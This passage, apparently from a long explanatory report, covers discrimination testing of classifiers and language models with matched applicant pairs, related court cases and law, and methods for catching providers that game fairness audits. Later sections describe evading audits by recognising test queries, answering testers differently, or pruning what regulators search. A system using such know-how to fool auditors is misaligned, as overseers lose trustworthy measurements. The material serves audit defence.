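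| Barach, census data | Sex, race and age fields | Decisions that changed | 8.0% | Depends on the attribute |

Karvonen and Marks agree with Arcuschin and colleagues on the direction, but their findings are only partly independent because the two studies share CVs and several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

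This is the opposite of the direction Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. It may be because companies train their models to avoid discriminating against women and minorities and the training overcorrects, but neither study tests this. A model trained on past outcomes, like Barach's, has no such training and can reproduce the disadvantages in its data.

The type of program also matters. Yashwant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, who used language models to retrieve CVs that matched a job and found many of the racial and gender disparities seen in older hiring software. A model that measures how similar two texts are does a different task from a chatbot that gives a yes-or-no decision with reasons, so a finding about one does not predict how the other will behave, even if both are called language models.

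The same program, with the same preference for a name, can produce different gaps in acceptance rates depending on what share of people it accepts. Suppose a model gives applicants scores that follow a bell curve, and a certain name adds a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model invites 98% of the other applicants, it will invite 98.4% of those with the name, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If it invites half of the others, the gap is 4.0 points, and if it invites 10%, the gap is 1.9 points.

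If a simple prompt leads a model to accept almost everyone, there is little room for a gap in acceptance rates, and a stricter prompt may reveal a preference that was already there. An and colleagues, whom Karvonen and Marks cite, found gaps of only 1% to 2% with prompts that included job descriptions and locations. We would also need the overall acceptance rates to tell whether their models were less biased.

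### From a general model to an employer's system

A test of a general model can show that its output changes with a name or a college under certain instructions. An employer who uses that model supplies other instructions, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that even the company description can change the outcome. A published test therefore can't estimate the gap in the employer's system or rule one out, but a gap in the test is a good reason to check that system.

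The employer's data and procedures matter too. The employer may remove names before the model reads the CVs, although a college or club can still suggest race or sex. If the system ranks applicants against each other instead of judging them one at a time, a small change in score may change only who gets the last place on a shortlist.

People may then reverse the model's effect. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have Black and white names, and a model passes on 33 of every 100 with Black names and 30 of every 100 with white names. If recruiters interview a third of those passed on from each group, they interview 11 applicants with Black names for every 10 with white names. But if the recruiters favour white names as strongly as the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study did, they would interview about a quarter fewer applicants with Black names than with white names, even though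 a paired test of the model alone would find a bias towards Black names.

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending pairs through its own system, with the real prompt, job description and cut-off. Suppose changing a name alters the decision for 5% of applicants, and four out of five of these changes favour the same group. The gap is then 3 percentage points, similar to many that Arcuschin and colleagues found. With about 500 pairs, the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting it. To measure the effect of the whole hiring process, the employer would also need to have its recruiters assess the pairs, without telling them which applications were invented.

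## Is an incoherent pair evidence of unlawful discrimination?

An incoherent pair can be strong evidence of unlawful discrimination, but it cannot prove a legal case alone. It proves that a program's answer depends on a protected attribute. Whether that is illegal depends on local law, what the program was deciding and who lost out.

Most discrimination laws distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating somebody less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A nightclub that refuses people for their skin colour discriminates directly. A lender that decides by postcode may discriminate indirectly, although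 it could try to show that it needs postcodes to predict who will repay.

An incoherent pair is relevant to direct discrimination because the matching legitimate features make the two situations comparable. It is little help with indirect discrimination, which can occur without any incoherent pairs.

In the United States, disparate treatment also requires intent to discriminate, though not hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund. Women live longer on average, so the employer had a statistical reason, but it had deliberately set contributions by sex. A bank that writes sex into its formula is in much the same position. An employer's intent is harder to determine if it bought a language model that turned out to prefer certain names. A tester could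 make the employer aware of the preference by sending it her pairs, but the employer could know about the effect without intending it.

A claimant in a French criminal court must prove intent, according to *Le test de discrimination, une méthodologie à respecter* (2020), a guide from the Défenseur des droits, France's equality ombudsman. In a civil or administrative court, the claimant needs only facts that suggest discrimination, deliberate or not, and the other side must then justify the difference in treatment.

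The same law applies when the pair favours a group that is usually disadvantaged. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof in employment cases. A man could therefore rely on the kind of gap researchers have found in language models, which mostly favoured women.

### An applicant who changed her birth date

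A woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English online to students in China, and its software rejected her. HR Dive reports that she applied again about a day later with the same information except for a more recent date of birth. This time the company offered her an interview.

She had produced an incoherent pair with two queries. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, and it sued the company in May 2022. According to the EEOC (2025), iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant. The settlement also bars it from asking applicants for their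 date of birth before offering them a job.

The parties settled, so no judge decided how strong the pair was as evidence. The case file, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, indicates that a claimant with such a pair must also show that the law covers the decision. The age discrimination act protects employees, and the parties planned to begin by gathering evidence on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors. If they were contractors, even a perfect pair might not have helped under this law.

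The law must also cover the attribute in the range where the decisions conflict. The act protects people aged 40 and over, so a pair aged 24 and 30 would not support a claim under it. Because the company set different age limits for women and men, its software rejected a woman of 57 but not a man of 57. That pair would suggest sex discrimination, but the EEOC sued only over age.

Next, the claimant has to connect the tested system with the decision. At iTutorGroup this was easy, because the software rejected people automatically. If a program only advises a recruiter, or if the employer uses different settings from the tester's, the claimant can't show from the pair alone why the employer rejected a particular person.

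The claimant must also show that a real person was affected. In the iTutorGroup case, the rejected application was the applicant's own, and only the younger version was false. An automated search often invents both applicants, who may not resemble any real person. Even a biased program may have rejected the claimant for a legitimate reason. A claimant can avoid this problem by using her own application as half of the pair.

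Finally, the law may allow the distinction. US employers can set an age limit if age is a genuine requirement of the job, but that would be hard to argue for an online tutoring job. Legal exceptions matter much more in insurance.

### Sex and age in insurance

A 2004 EU directive set the general rule that using sex in insurance calculations must not make individuals' premiums differ. *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes an exception in the directive that let member states permit different premiums if relevant and accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. Two individuals and the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's version of this exception.

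The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception in March 2011, effective 21 December 2012. WLR Daily's *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) explains that the court did so because the exception let countries depart from equal treatment with no time limit. The ruling did not depend on whether the insurers' statistics were accurate. In a country that used the exception, an insurer could lawfully give different quotes to a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications on 20 December 2012, but not to the same pair the next day, even if its program had not changed.

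The general rule applies to individual premiums, which a pair also compares. An insurer that charges some women more and some men more therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the differences cancel out. This matters for the Italian car insurance quotes, where the median difference between men and women was zero but individual quotes often differed. A claimant would still have to show which insurer used sex, and a comparison of quotes averaged across several companies cannot show that.

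The Défenseur des droits notes that French premiums for supplementary health insurance may lawfully vary with age, so a pair that differs only in age may reflect only lawful pricing. In the United States, whether an insurer may use an attribute can depend on the state. California has banned the use of sex in setting car insurance premiums since 2019, while many other states allow it.

### The Finnish credit decision

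A Finnish tribunal has ruled on a comparison very close to an incoherent pair. In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. He lived in a sparsely populated area and had no recorded payment defaults. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service gave him points based on how common poor credit records were among people of his sex, age, language and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company did not look at his income.

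The applicant would have qualified if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Either change alone would have reversed the decision, so his application belonged to at least two incoherent pairs. In April 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination. The tribunal ordered the company to stop or pay a fine of €100,000, and the company did not appeal.

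The tribunal said the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It did not accept group statistics as a substitute for assessing his own finances, even though men do default more often. The company was also responsible for its decision, although it had bought the score from someone else.

However, the tribunal had more evidence than a pair of labels. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman had investigated for more than a year and knew which factors went into the score. AlgorithmWatch mentions no test queries. The ruling therefore supports the reasoning behind incoherent pairs, but it does not settle how a court would treat pairs from a tester who knows nothing else about the system.

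### Can a tester sue?

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. A tester who never wanted the flat or the job may seem to have no such injury. The leading case on testers is the US Supreme Court's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing organisation sent one Black tester and one white tester to a landlord near Richmond, Virginia. They alleged that the landlord told the Black tester it had no vacancies but told the white tester it did.

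The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. The Court held that lying to the Black tester would have violated this right even if she expected it and had no intention of renting. Her claim failed, however, because she had missed the 180-day limit. The white tester had no standing as a tester because he had heard the truth, so only the person who gets the worse answer can bring this kind of claim. The organisation could sue on its own behalf if the landlord's practices had impaired its counselling work and drained its resources.

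It is less clear who would be injured if a researcher invented both applicants. The tester in *Havens* was a Black woman who said she had received false information herself, but a researcher who enters 200 invented names in a form is not one of the applicants. Other laws may also lack the housing act's broad right to information.

Later decisions have made standing harder to predict. Cole (2022) argues that *Havens* conflicts with *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a violated right must have a close historical or common-law analogue. In 2023, the Court took up a case about a tester of hotel websites but dismissed it as moot without deciding whether she had standing.

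The Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) applied *Havens* to an algorithm. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for a home in Manhattan. She and a white friend sat side by side and searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria. According to her complaint, the friend saw more advertisements, including some in places that suited Vargas better. She said Facebook's tools had let advertisers exclude people like her.

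A lower court had dismissed the claim, but two of the three appeal judges let it continue. They did not require Vargas to name particular advertisements, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them. They added that she would lose later if she could not prove she had missed at least one paid advertisement, since only paid ones used the targeting tools. The third judge would have dismissed the case. He noted that Vargas had not said whether her friend's extra advertisements were paid, although Facebook labels paid ones "Sponsored".

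The two accounts differed in much more than ethnicity, so the searches were not an incoherent pair. Vargas alleged in her own complaint that Facebook used what it knew about her, including that she was disabled and a single parent. The comparison was enough for the lawsuit to continue, but that requires far less than winning, and the ruling is not binding precedent.

### How French law admits testing

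France has settled the question of standing by statute. Under article 225-3-1 of the penal code, discrimination remains an offence even if the victim asked for the service only to expose it. The offence carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, according to a French Senate report. A 2006 law recognised testing as evidence in criminal cases, and a 2017 law extended this to civil cases, according to a French National Assembly document.

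The Défenseur des droits explicitly includes online forms for credit and insurance among the things people can test. Its instructions are stricter than a simple comparison of two labels:

1. Somebody must first have experienced the suspected discrimination, or reported it to an association.
2. The tester enters the profile of the person exposed to discrimination, then a few minutes later a similar profile without the protected attribute.
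3. She completes every step for both profiles, and checks drop-down fields carefully.
4. She keeps screenshots and records the date, time, web address and her computer's IP address.

The short interval makes it less likely that a change in the service explains the difference, but the fixed order can bias the results. Entering the first profile again at the end would help rule out both explanations.

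The guide advises against using this method for long, complex selection procedures, such as a whole recruitment process. It also treats a successful test as creating a presumption of discrimination, which the provider can rebut. For example, a lender might produce a record showing that its second decision used different information.

### Why the Apple Card couples were not matched pairs

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score, according to Banking Dive. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak raised similar concerns, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

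The regulator reported in March 2021. Its evidence included several thousand pages of records and written responses, interviews with applicants and witnesses, and data on about 400,000 New York applicants (Crowdfund Insider, 2021). It examined both kinds of discrimination, looking for signs that the bank had intentionally judged people by sex and using the applicants' data to check for unequal outcomes (FindKnowDo, *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*).

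The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and the bank could explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the department.

The bank assessed each person's credit scores, debts, income, use of available credit, missed payments and other credit history, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Spouses can differ in all of these, although couples had assumed that sharing money made them equivalent applicants. The department's announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate*, gives the example of an authorised user of a spouse's credit card. Lenders do not have to treat her like the account holder, although she may believe that both spouses have the same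 credit record.

The spouses' legitimate features, a_l and b_l, were different, so a lender that ignored sex could still have given them very different limits. The 20-fold gap was a good reason to investigate, but its size alone could not show whether sex was the cause.

The regulator's finding of "generally similar outcomes" describes a large group and could be true even if sex changed a few individual decisions. The bank had a programme to ensure that its model ignored prohibited characteristics. If that programme worked, incoherent-pair testing would have found nothing, but the bank's treatment of authorised users could still have disadvantaged women indirectly if more women than men relied on a spouse's account. The department checked for unequal outcomes and found no violation, but its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, said that the rules on credit scoring and lending discrimination needed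 strengthening.

An outsider could hardly have run a matched test. Lenders look up applicants' credit files, so a tester cannot simply submit the same credit history under a different first name, and making false statements to a bank can be a crime. A regulator with access to the model could run a copy of it and change one field at a time, but the accounts of the Apple Card inquiry describe only a comparison of similar real applicants.

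### US policy and New York City's audits

An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but it did not repeal the statutes. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the EEOC's cases, points out that private claimants can still sue employers over disparate impact, and that some state and local laws also recognise such claims.

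The order does not affect disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination for which pairs are most useful. This gives pairs more weight in complaints to a federal agency. It also creates a risk for providers that use the protected attribute to try to equalise group rates, because a rejected applicant could present the resulting incoherent pairs as evidence of disparate treatment.

New York City's law, by contrast, focuses on selection rates across groups. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. The four-fifths rule uses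 the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum for it.

Such an audit can miss incoherent pairs. It would have found little wrong with Galhotra and colleagues' decision tree B, because the pairs favouring men mostly offset those favouring women. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to compare age groups, so the audit it requires would not have exposed iTutorGroup's age limits.

### The EU AI Act

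The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, but it does not prescribe paired tests. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list, so the Italian insurers' pricing would not be subject to these duties.

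Lawmakers have postponed the duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the start date for systems used in employment and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date.

As of December 2026, someone who suspects a lender's or employer's program of discrimination therefore cannot rely on these duties, but can still use existing equality laws. Svea Ekonomi lost its case under such laws six years before the AI Act became law.

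The amendment also makes it easier for companies to look for discrimination themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This mainly helps companies measure group disparities, since a paired test can use invented profiles instead of personal data.

### Permission to send queries

Many websites' terms of service forbid false profiles, and US researchers worried that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers planned to create fictitious job-seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in March 2020 that merely violating a public website's terms does not break the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it.

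The following year, the Supreme Court narrowed the same law in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether the law covers limits written only in a contract. *Sandvig* is a trial court's decision, so other courts do not have to follow it. Neither ruling requires a website to answer a tester, and a provider can still close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, in order to study systemic risks. These risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so the data might help researchers investigate how a large platform selects job advertisements. The Act does not give them a general right to create false accounts, and it does not cover an ordinary bank's or employer's own software.

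EU data protection law gives individuals a different kind of access. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation could reveal an incoherent pair without any test, by giving the result for an application that differed from hers only in a protected attribute. But she would have to trust the provider's account of its own system unless she could submit the altered application herself.

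## What if the provider answers testers differently from other users?

A black-box test covers only the answers the tester received. A provider that recognises her queries can use one classifier for them and another for everyone else's, and she cannot detect this from the labels alone. This deception goes further than a false explanation, because the label itself is not the one an ordinary user would have got.

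Answering testers differently mainly affects tests that find no incoherent pairs. Such a result may mean that the classifier is unbiased, or only that the provider is showing the tester unbiased answers. An incoherent pair remains good evidence, because a provider gains nothing by showing testers discrimination that it does not practise on its customers.

Matched queries can be easy to recognise, because few real customers submit two applications that agree in 23 of 24 fields, and hardly any do so within minutes. A regulator may be unable to hide its testing at all, because current practice requires auditors to notify the provider in advance (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025). Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a provider can hide a group disparity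 of one percentage point by changing two answers out of 400.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

A Reuters investigation shows how a company can prepare for a test it expects (Carrier Management, 2025; Interaksyon, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that they would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Internal documents show that Meta knew the regulators were judging it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms.

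Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the staff were finding fewer than 100 of these advertisements a week. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

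Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The case therefore differs from one where testers and users get different answers to the same query. But the regulators used their searches as a sample of all the advertising in Japan, and because Meta had already removed scams from that sample, it was a poor guide to the rest.

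Researchers have had similar trouble with Meta. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention inconsistent data in Social Science One, a programme that shared the company's data with academics. They also mention a study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the site's recommendation algorithm behaved differently than it had before. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone, since companies change their algorithms for many reasons.

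### Comparing the answers with private data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that a tester check the provider's honesty as well as its fairness. Before the audit, she collects cases with known correct answers from independent sources. If she is auditing a social network's filter for harmful posts, for example, she might include posts that any reasonable filter would let through. She sends all the cases to the provider and then checks two things:

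1. whether the group disparity in the answers is small enough;
2. whether the answers are within a chosen tolerance of her reference labels.

A provider that alters its answers to pass the first check may move them too far from the correct labels and fail the second.

This works only if the reference data stay private. A provider that knows the labels and the tolerance can choose answers that satisfy both conditions, unless no answers could pass the audit. A public benchmark therefore cannot serve as the reference, however accurate its labels are.

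The chance of detection depends on how unequal the reference labels are. Let δ be the distance from these labels to the nearest set of answers with no disparity, and let τ be the tolerance. If δ is zero, the second check never catches a provider that alters its answers as little as possible, because altering them does not move them further from the reference labels. If δ equals τ, the check always catches such a provider.

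For values in between, the published formula appears to have a sign error, since it gives a probability of 125% for three answers and δ = τ/2. With the sign corrected, the probability for three answers is (δ/τ)³, or 12.5% in this case. The probability rises quickly with the size of the audit, reaching about 74% for 400 answers even if δ is only a tenth of τ. These figures assume that all honest sets of answers within the tolerance are equally likely, so experiments are a better guide to real audits.

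Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and to recognise attributes such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The simulated providers could conceal disparities of 10 to 20 percentage points if nobody checked their honesty. The tester then set her tolerance at the error rate of the best model trained for the task. For smiles, the disparity a provider could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 queries. In the other three settings shown, providers could still hide some disparity even in the largest audits.

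Even models whose answers had not been altered disagreed with the reference labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so the tester has to tolerate about as many disagreements and can miss altered answers among them. Credit decisions are probably harder to check than whether someone is smiling, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But the method needs only the provider's answers.

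### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues published a protocol in August 2026 that hides which questions matter to the tester. It has four steps:

1. The provider and the tester agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 applications.
2. The provider labels all of them and sends the tester a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint that lets her detect any later change to the labels.
3. The tester draws a random audit set of, say, 400 applications. She fetches their labels by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing to its owner which ones.
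4. She calculates the group disparity from these labels.

The provider can no longer adapt its answers to the audit set, so it would have to alter answers throughout the candidate set. To catch it, the tester includes some cases whose true answers she already knows, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. She can get these answers from human labellers or from the provider's public service. Suppose the provider has changed m of n answers, and each canary has a probability q of passing as an ordinary case. Then each canary exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one of k canaries does so is

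1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

If the provider has changed 2 of 400 answers and q is 0.8, five canaries have only a 2% chance of revealing this (1 − 0.996⁵). A 95% chance would require 748 canaries, more than the whole audit set. If the provider has changed 40 answers, 36 canaries are enough for the same 95% chance.

In a hidden audit, n is the size of the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to three datasets, assuming a provider wants to hide half of its disparity. The table shows four of their seven settings, with 50 canaries and a candidate set twice the size of the audit set.

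| Data and attribute | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), sex | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

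Detection depends on the share of answers the provider changes. In these settings, the provider changes four times as many answers in a set twice as large, so the share doubles.

The doubling comes partly from how the figures were calculated. A provider that does not know the audit set has to leave a safety margin, because a random sample may show more disparity than the full candidate set. In all seven settings, the margin in Godinot and colleagues' theorem exceeds the permitted disparity, so their figures for the hidden audit assume that the provider removes its disparity completely. But the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer may also be enough. For race in COMPAS, a rough calculation from ordinary sampling error gives a detection rate nearer 75% than 90%, if about half of the people get each label.

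This protocol requires more of the provider, which has to accept the candidate set, label all of it and run the retrieval software. The provider does not have to change its model or reveal more labels than in an ordinary audit. Retrieval is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds per lookup in a one-gibibyte database. A regulator might be able to impose this protocol, but a private user could not.

### Adapting these methods to pairs

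Both methods were designed to measure group disparity. Hiding the audit set is less effective when testing pairs, because the provider sees the whole candidate set and may notice the matched profiles in it. To remove every incoherent pair from the set, the provider would still have to change at least one answer in each incoherent pair.

Suppose the set contains 5,000 separate pairs and 4.25% of them are incoherent, the rate for all four protected features in the German Credit experiment. The provider must change at least 213 of the 10,000 answers, and 50 canaries (with q at 0.8) have a 58% chance of exposing the provider. If 0.27% are incoherent, the rate for the sex/status code, the provider needs to change only 14 answers, and the chance falls to about 5%.

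A tester without the provider's cooperation can make her pairs harder to spot by sending the two halves from separate accounts and at different times. But the two answers may then conflict because of a hidden input or a new model, so she also needs to send pairs of identical inputs, separated in the same way, as controls.

Suppose 3% of the identical pairs conflict, and the protected attribute changes the label for 4.25% of applicants. About 7.0% of the test pairs will then conflict, and the tester needs about 460 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She should randomise both the order and which account sends which version. Otherwise, a difference between the accounts could look like a preference for one group.

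She can also compare separated pairs with pairs sent together. Suppose 400 pairs sent together produce no conflicts, 400 separated pairs produce 28, and 400 separated identical pairs produce 12. The difference between 28 and 12 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01), and it suggests that the protected attribute causes conflicts in about 4% of pairs. At that rate, the chance of finding no conflicts in the 400 pairs sent together would be about one in 12 million. The service must be treating pairs sent together differently, but the reason may be innocent. For example, a fraud filter might detect a near-duplicate application and repeat the first decision.

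Decisions that real users have already received are a better reference than correct labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an auditor to have such decisions in general, but a modest number of volunteers could supply them for a paired test. Each volunteer shares an application and the decision on it. The tester submits an exact copy from a test account, then a twin that differs only in the protected attribute.

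| Volunteer's decision | Exact copy | Twin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | grant | An incoherent pair |
| refuse | grant | grant | The tester and the user get different answers |
| refuse | refuse | refuse | No sign of either problem |

Without the exact copy, the tester could mistake the second case for an incoherent pair. A new model or a noisy service could also give different answers to the same application, so the volunteer should resubmit hers on the same day that the tester resubmits the copy. If she is refused again and the copy is accepted again, the difference is probably due to the account.

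A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input should reproduce its own decisions exactly, so the tester does not have to tolerate an error rate of 10% to 20% here. If the provider gives testers a different answer for 5% of applications, 59 volunteers give the tester a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The comparison is impractical where the provider checks applicants' identities, as most lenders do.

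### When the model changes after the audit

A provider can answer honestly during an audit and then change its model, often for good reasons. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which changes would leave the audited group disparity unchanged. In their scheme, the provider tells the auditor what class of models it may switch to. The auditor uses labels from the current model to search that class for models with the same disparity. A "weak" audit has to find one such model, and a "strong" audit all of them.

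They tested this on a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability), which the provider might replace with a small neural network or an ensemble of decision trees. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated disparity was off by 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for student-performance data. A formal guarantee needs far more data. Their formula for a weak audit gives about 86,000 cases for a class of 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence.

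Two models with the same disparity can produce very different shares of incoherent pairs. The income lender with its €30,000 threshold accepts 60% of one group and 30% of the other, yet produces no incoherent pairs. If it switched to a lottery with the same two acceptance rates, ran a separate draw for each application and kept the result, 54% of pairs would be incoherent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

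For pairs, a provider could make the simpler promise to switch only between models that do not receive the protected attribute or anything calculated from it. These models cannot produce an incoherent pair. But an outsider cannot verify the promise from labels alone, and Ajarra and Basu's scheme also depends on the provider announcing its plans truthfully. The outsider therefore has to keep testing, preferably with new pairs because the provider has already seen the old ones.

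### Sharing an audit among several testers

Hospitals, employers and associations may each have realistic test cases that they are not allowed to share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for such organisations to audit a language model together. Each tester sends her own queries and reports only four counts: the number of queries about each of two groups, and the number in each group that received the favourable label. Adding up these counts gives the same disparity that one tester with all the queries would have found. Averaging the testers' separate estimates might not, because some testers may have cases mostly from one group and others mostly from the other.

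A tester who secretly works for the provider could report invented counts, and the others could not check them against her queries. The system, AUDITOPUS, therefore works in rounds and compares each tester's new counts with her own earlier ones. An honest tester draws her queries from the same collection every time, so her proportions stay roughly constant. A dishonest tester who keeps adjusting her counts to cancel out the others' will depart from her own record. If a tester's largest departure is S standard deviations, her new counts receive a weight of 1/(1 + S)², which is 1/4 for one standard deviation and 1/36 for five.

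Biswas and colleagues simulated audits with 20 honest testers and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The model under test, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted people's occupations from their biographies. Its disparity exceeded the permitted 5 points in every case. Without a defence, the model wrongly passed 97% of the audits. Taking the median of the testers' rates reduced this to 24%, and AUDITOPUS reduced it to 3%. All the remaining errors occurred where the true disparity was 6.3 points, just over the limit.

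The method assumes that the provider answers testers as it answers ordinary users, although the provider does not have to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the queries come from the testers' own private collections. The simulations assume that dishonest testers do not coordinate. A tester who kept her false counts consistent from round to round would also be harder to detect, but she could no longer adjust them to the other testers' results.

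In a shared search that uses invented profiles, anyone can check a pair that a tester reports by submitting it again. One confirmed pair is proof no matter how many testers reported none, so dishonest testers cannot outvote an honest one. They can hide the pairs they find, but this only makes pairs seem rarer than they are.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider could also prove facts about its classifier without revealing the model's weights. It would first publish a commitment, a string that binds the provider to one set of weights but keeps them secret. It could then give users zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about the weights is true and reveal nothing else. For example, it could prove that a particular answer came from the committed model.

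A proof of this kind for each answer would make a pair much stronger evidence. The proofs would show that both answers came from the model the provider has committed to use for everyone, so neither special treatment of the tester nor a change of model between the queries could explain the result. The tester would still have to find the pairs herself.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each user a certificate for their own application, so that the tester need not search for incoherent pairs. The certificate contains a radius, and the label is supposed to stay the same under any change to the protected features, even if the other features also change within that radius. An applicant with such a guarantee could not belong to an incoherent pair.

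The algorithm in the article does not quite establish this. It sets the protected features to each possible value in turn, measures how far the application is from the nearest change of label, and reports the smallest distance, but it does not compare the labels for the different values. If a classifier accepts every man and rejects every woman, the label never changes within either sex, so the algorithm would find no limit to the radius. The provider would also have to prove that the applicant gets the same label for every value of the protected features.

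On German Credit, with foreigner status as the protected feature, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. The neural networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, four and two units. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of earlier fairness proofs at about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The paper's system, PANDA, handled 2.9 million parameters, taking five minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it.

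PANDA can prove fairness properties, but its record is for a proof of robustness, meaning that small changes to one input do not alter its label. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion parameters, roughly 2,800 times as many as the model in that record.

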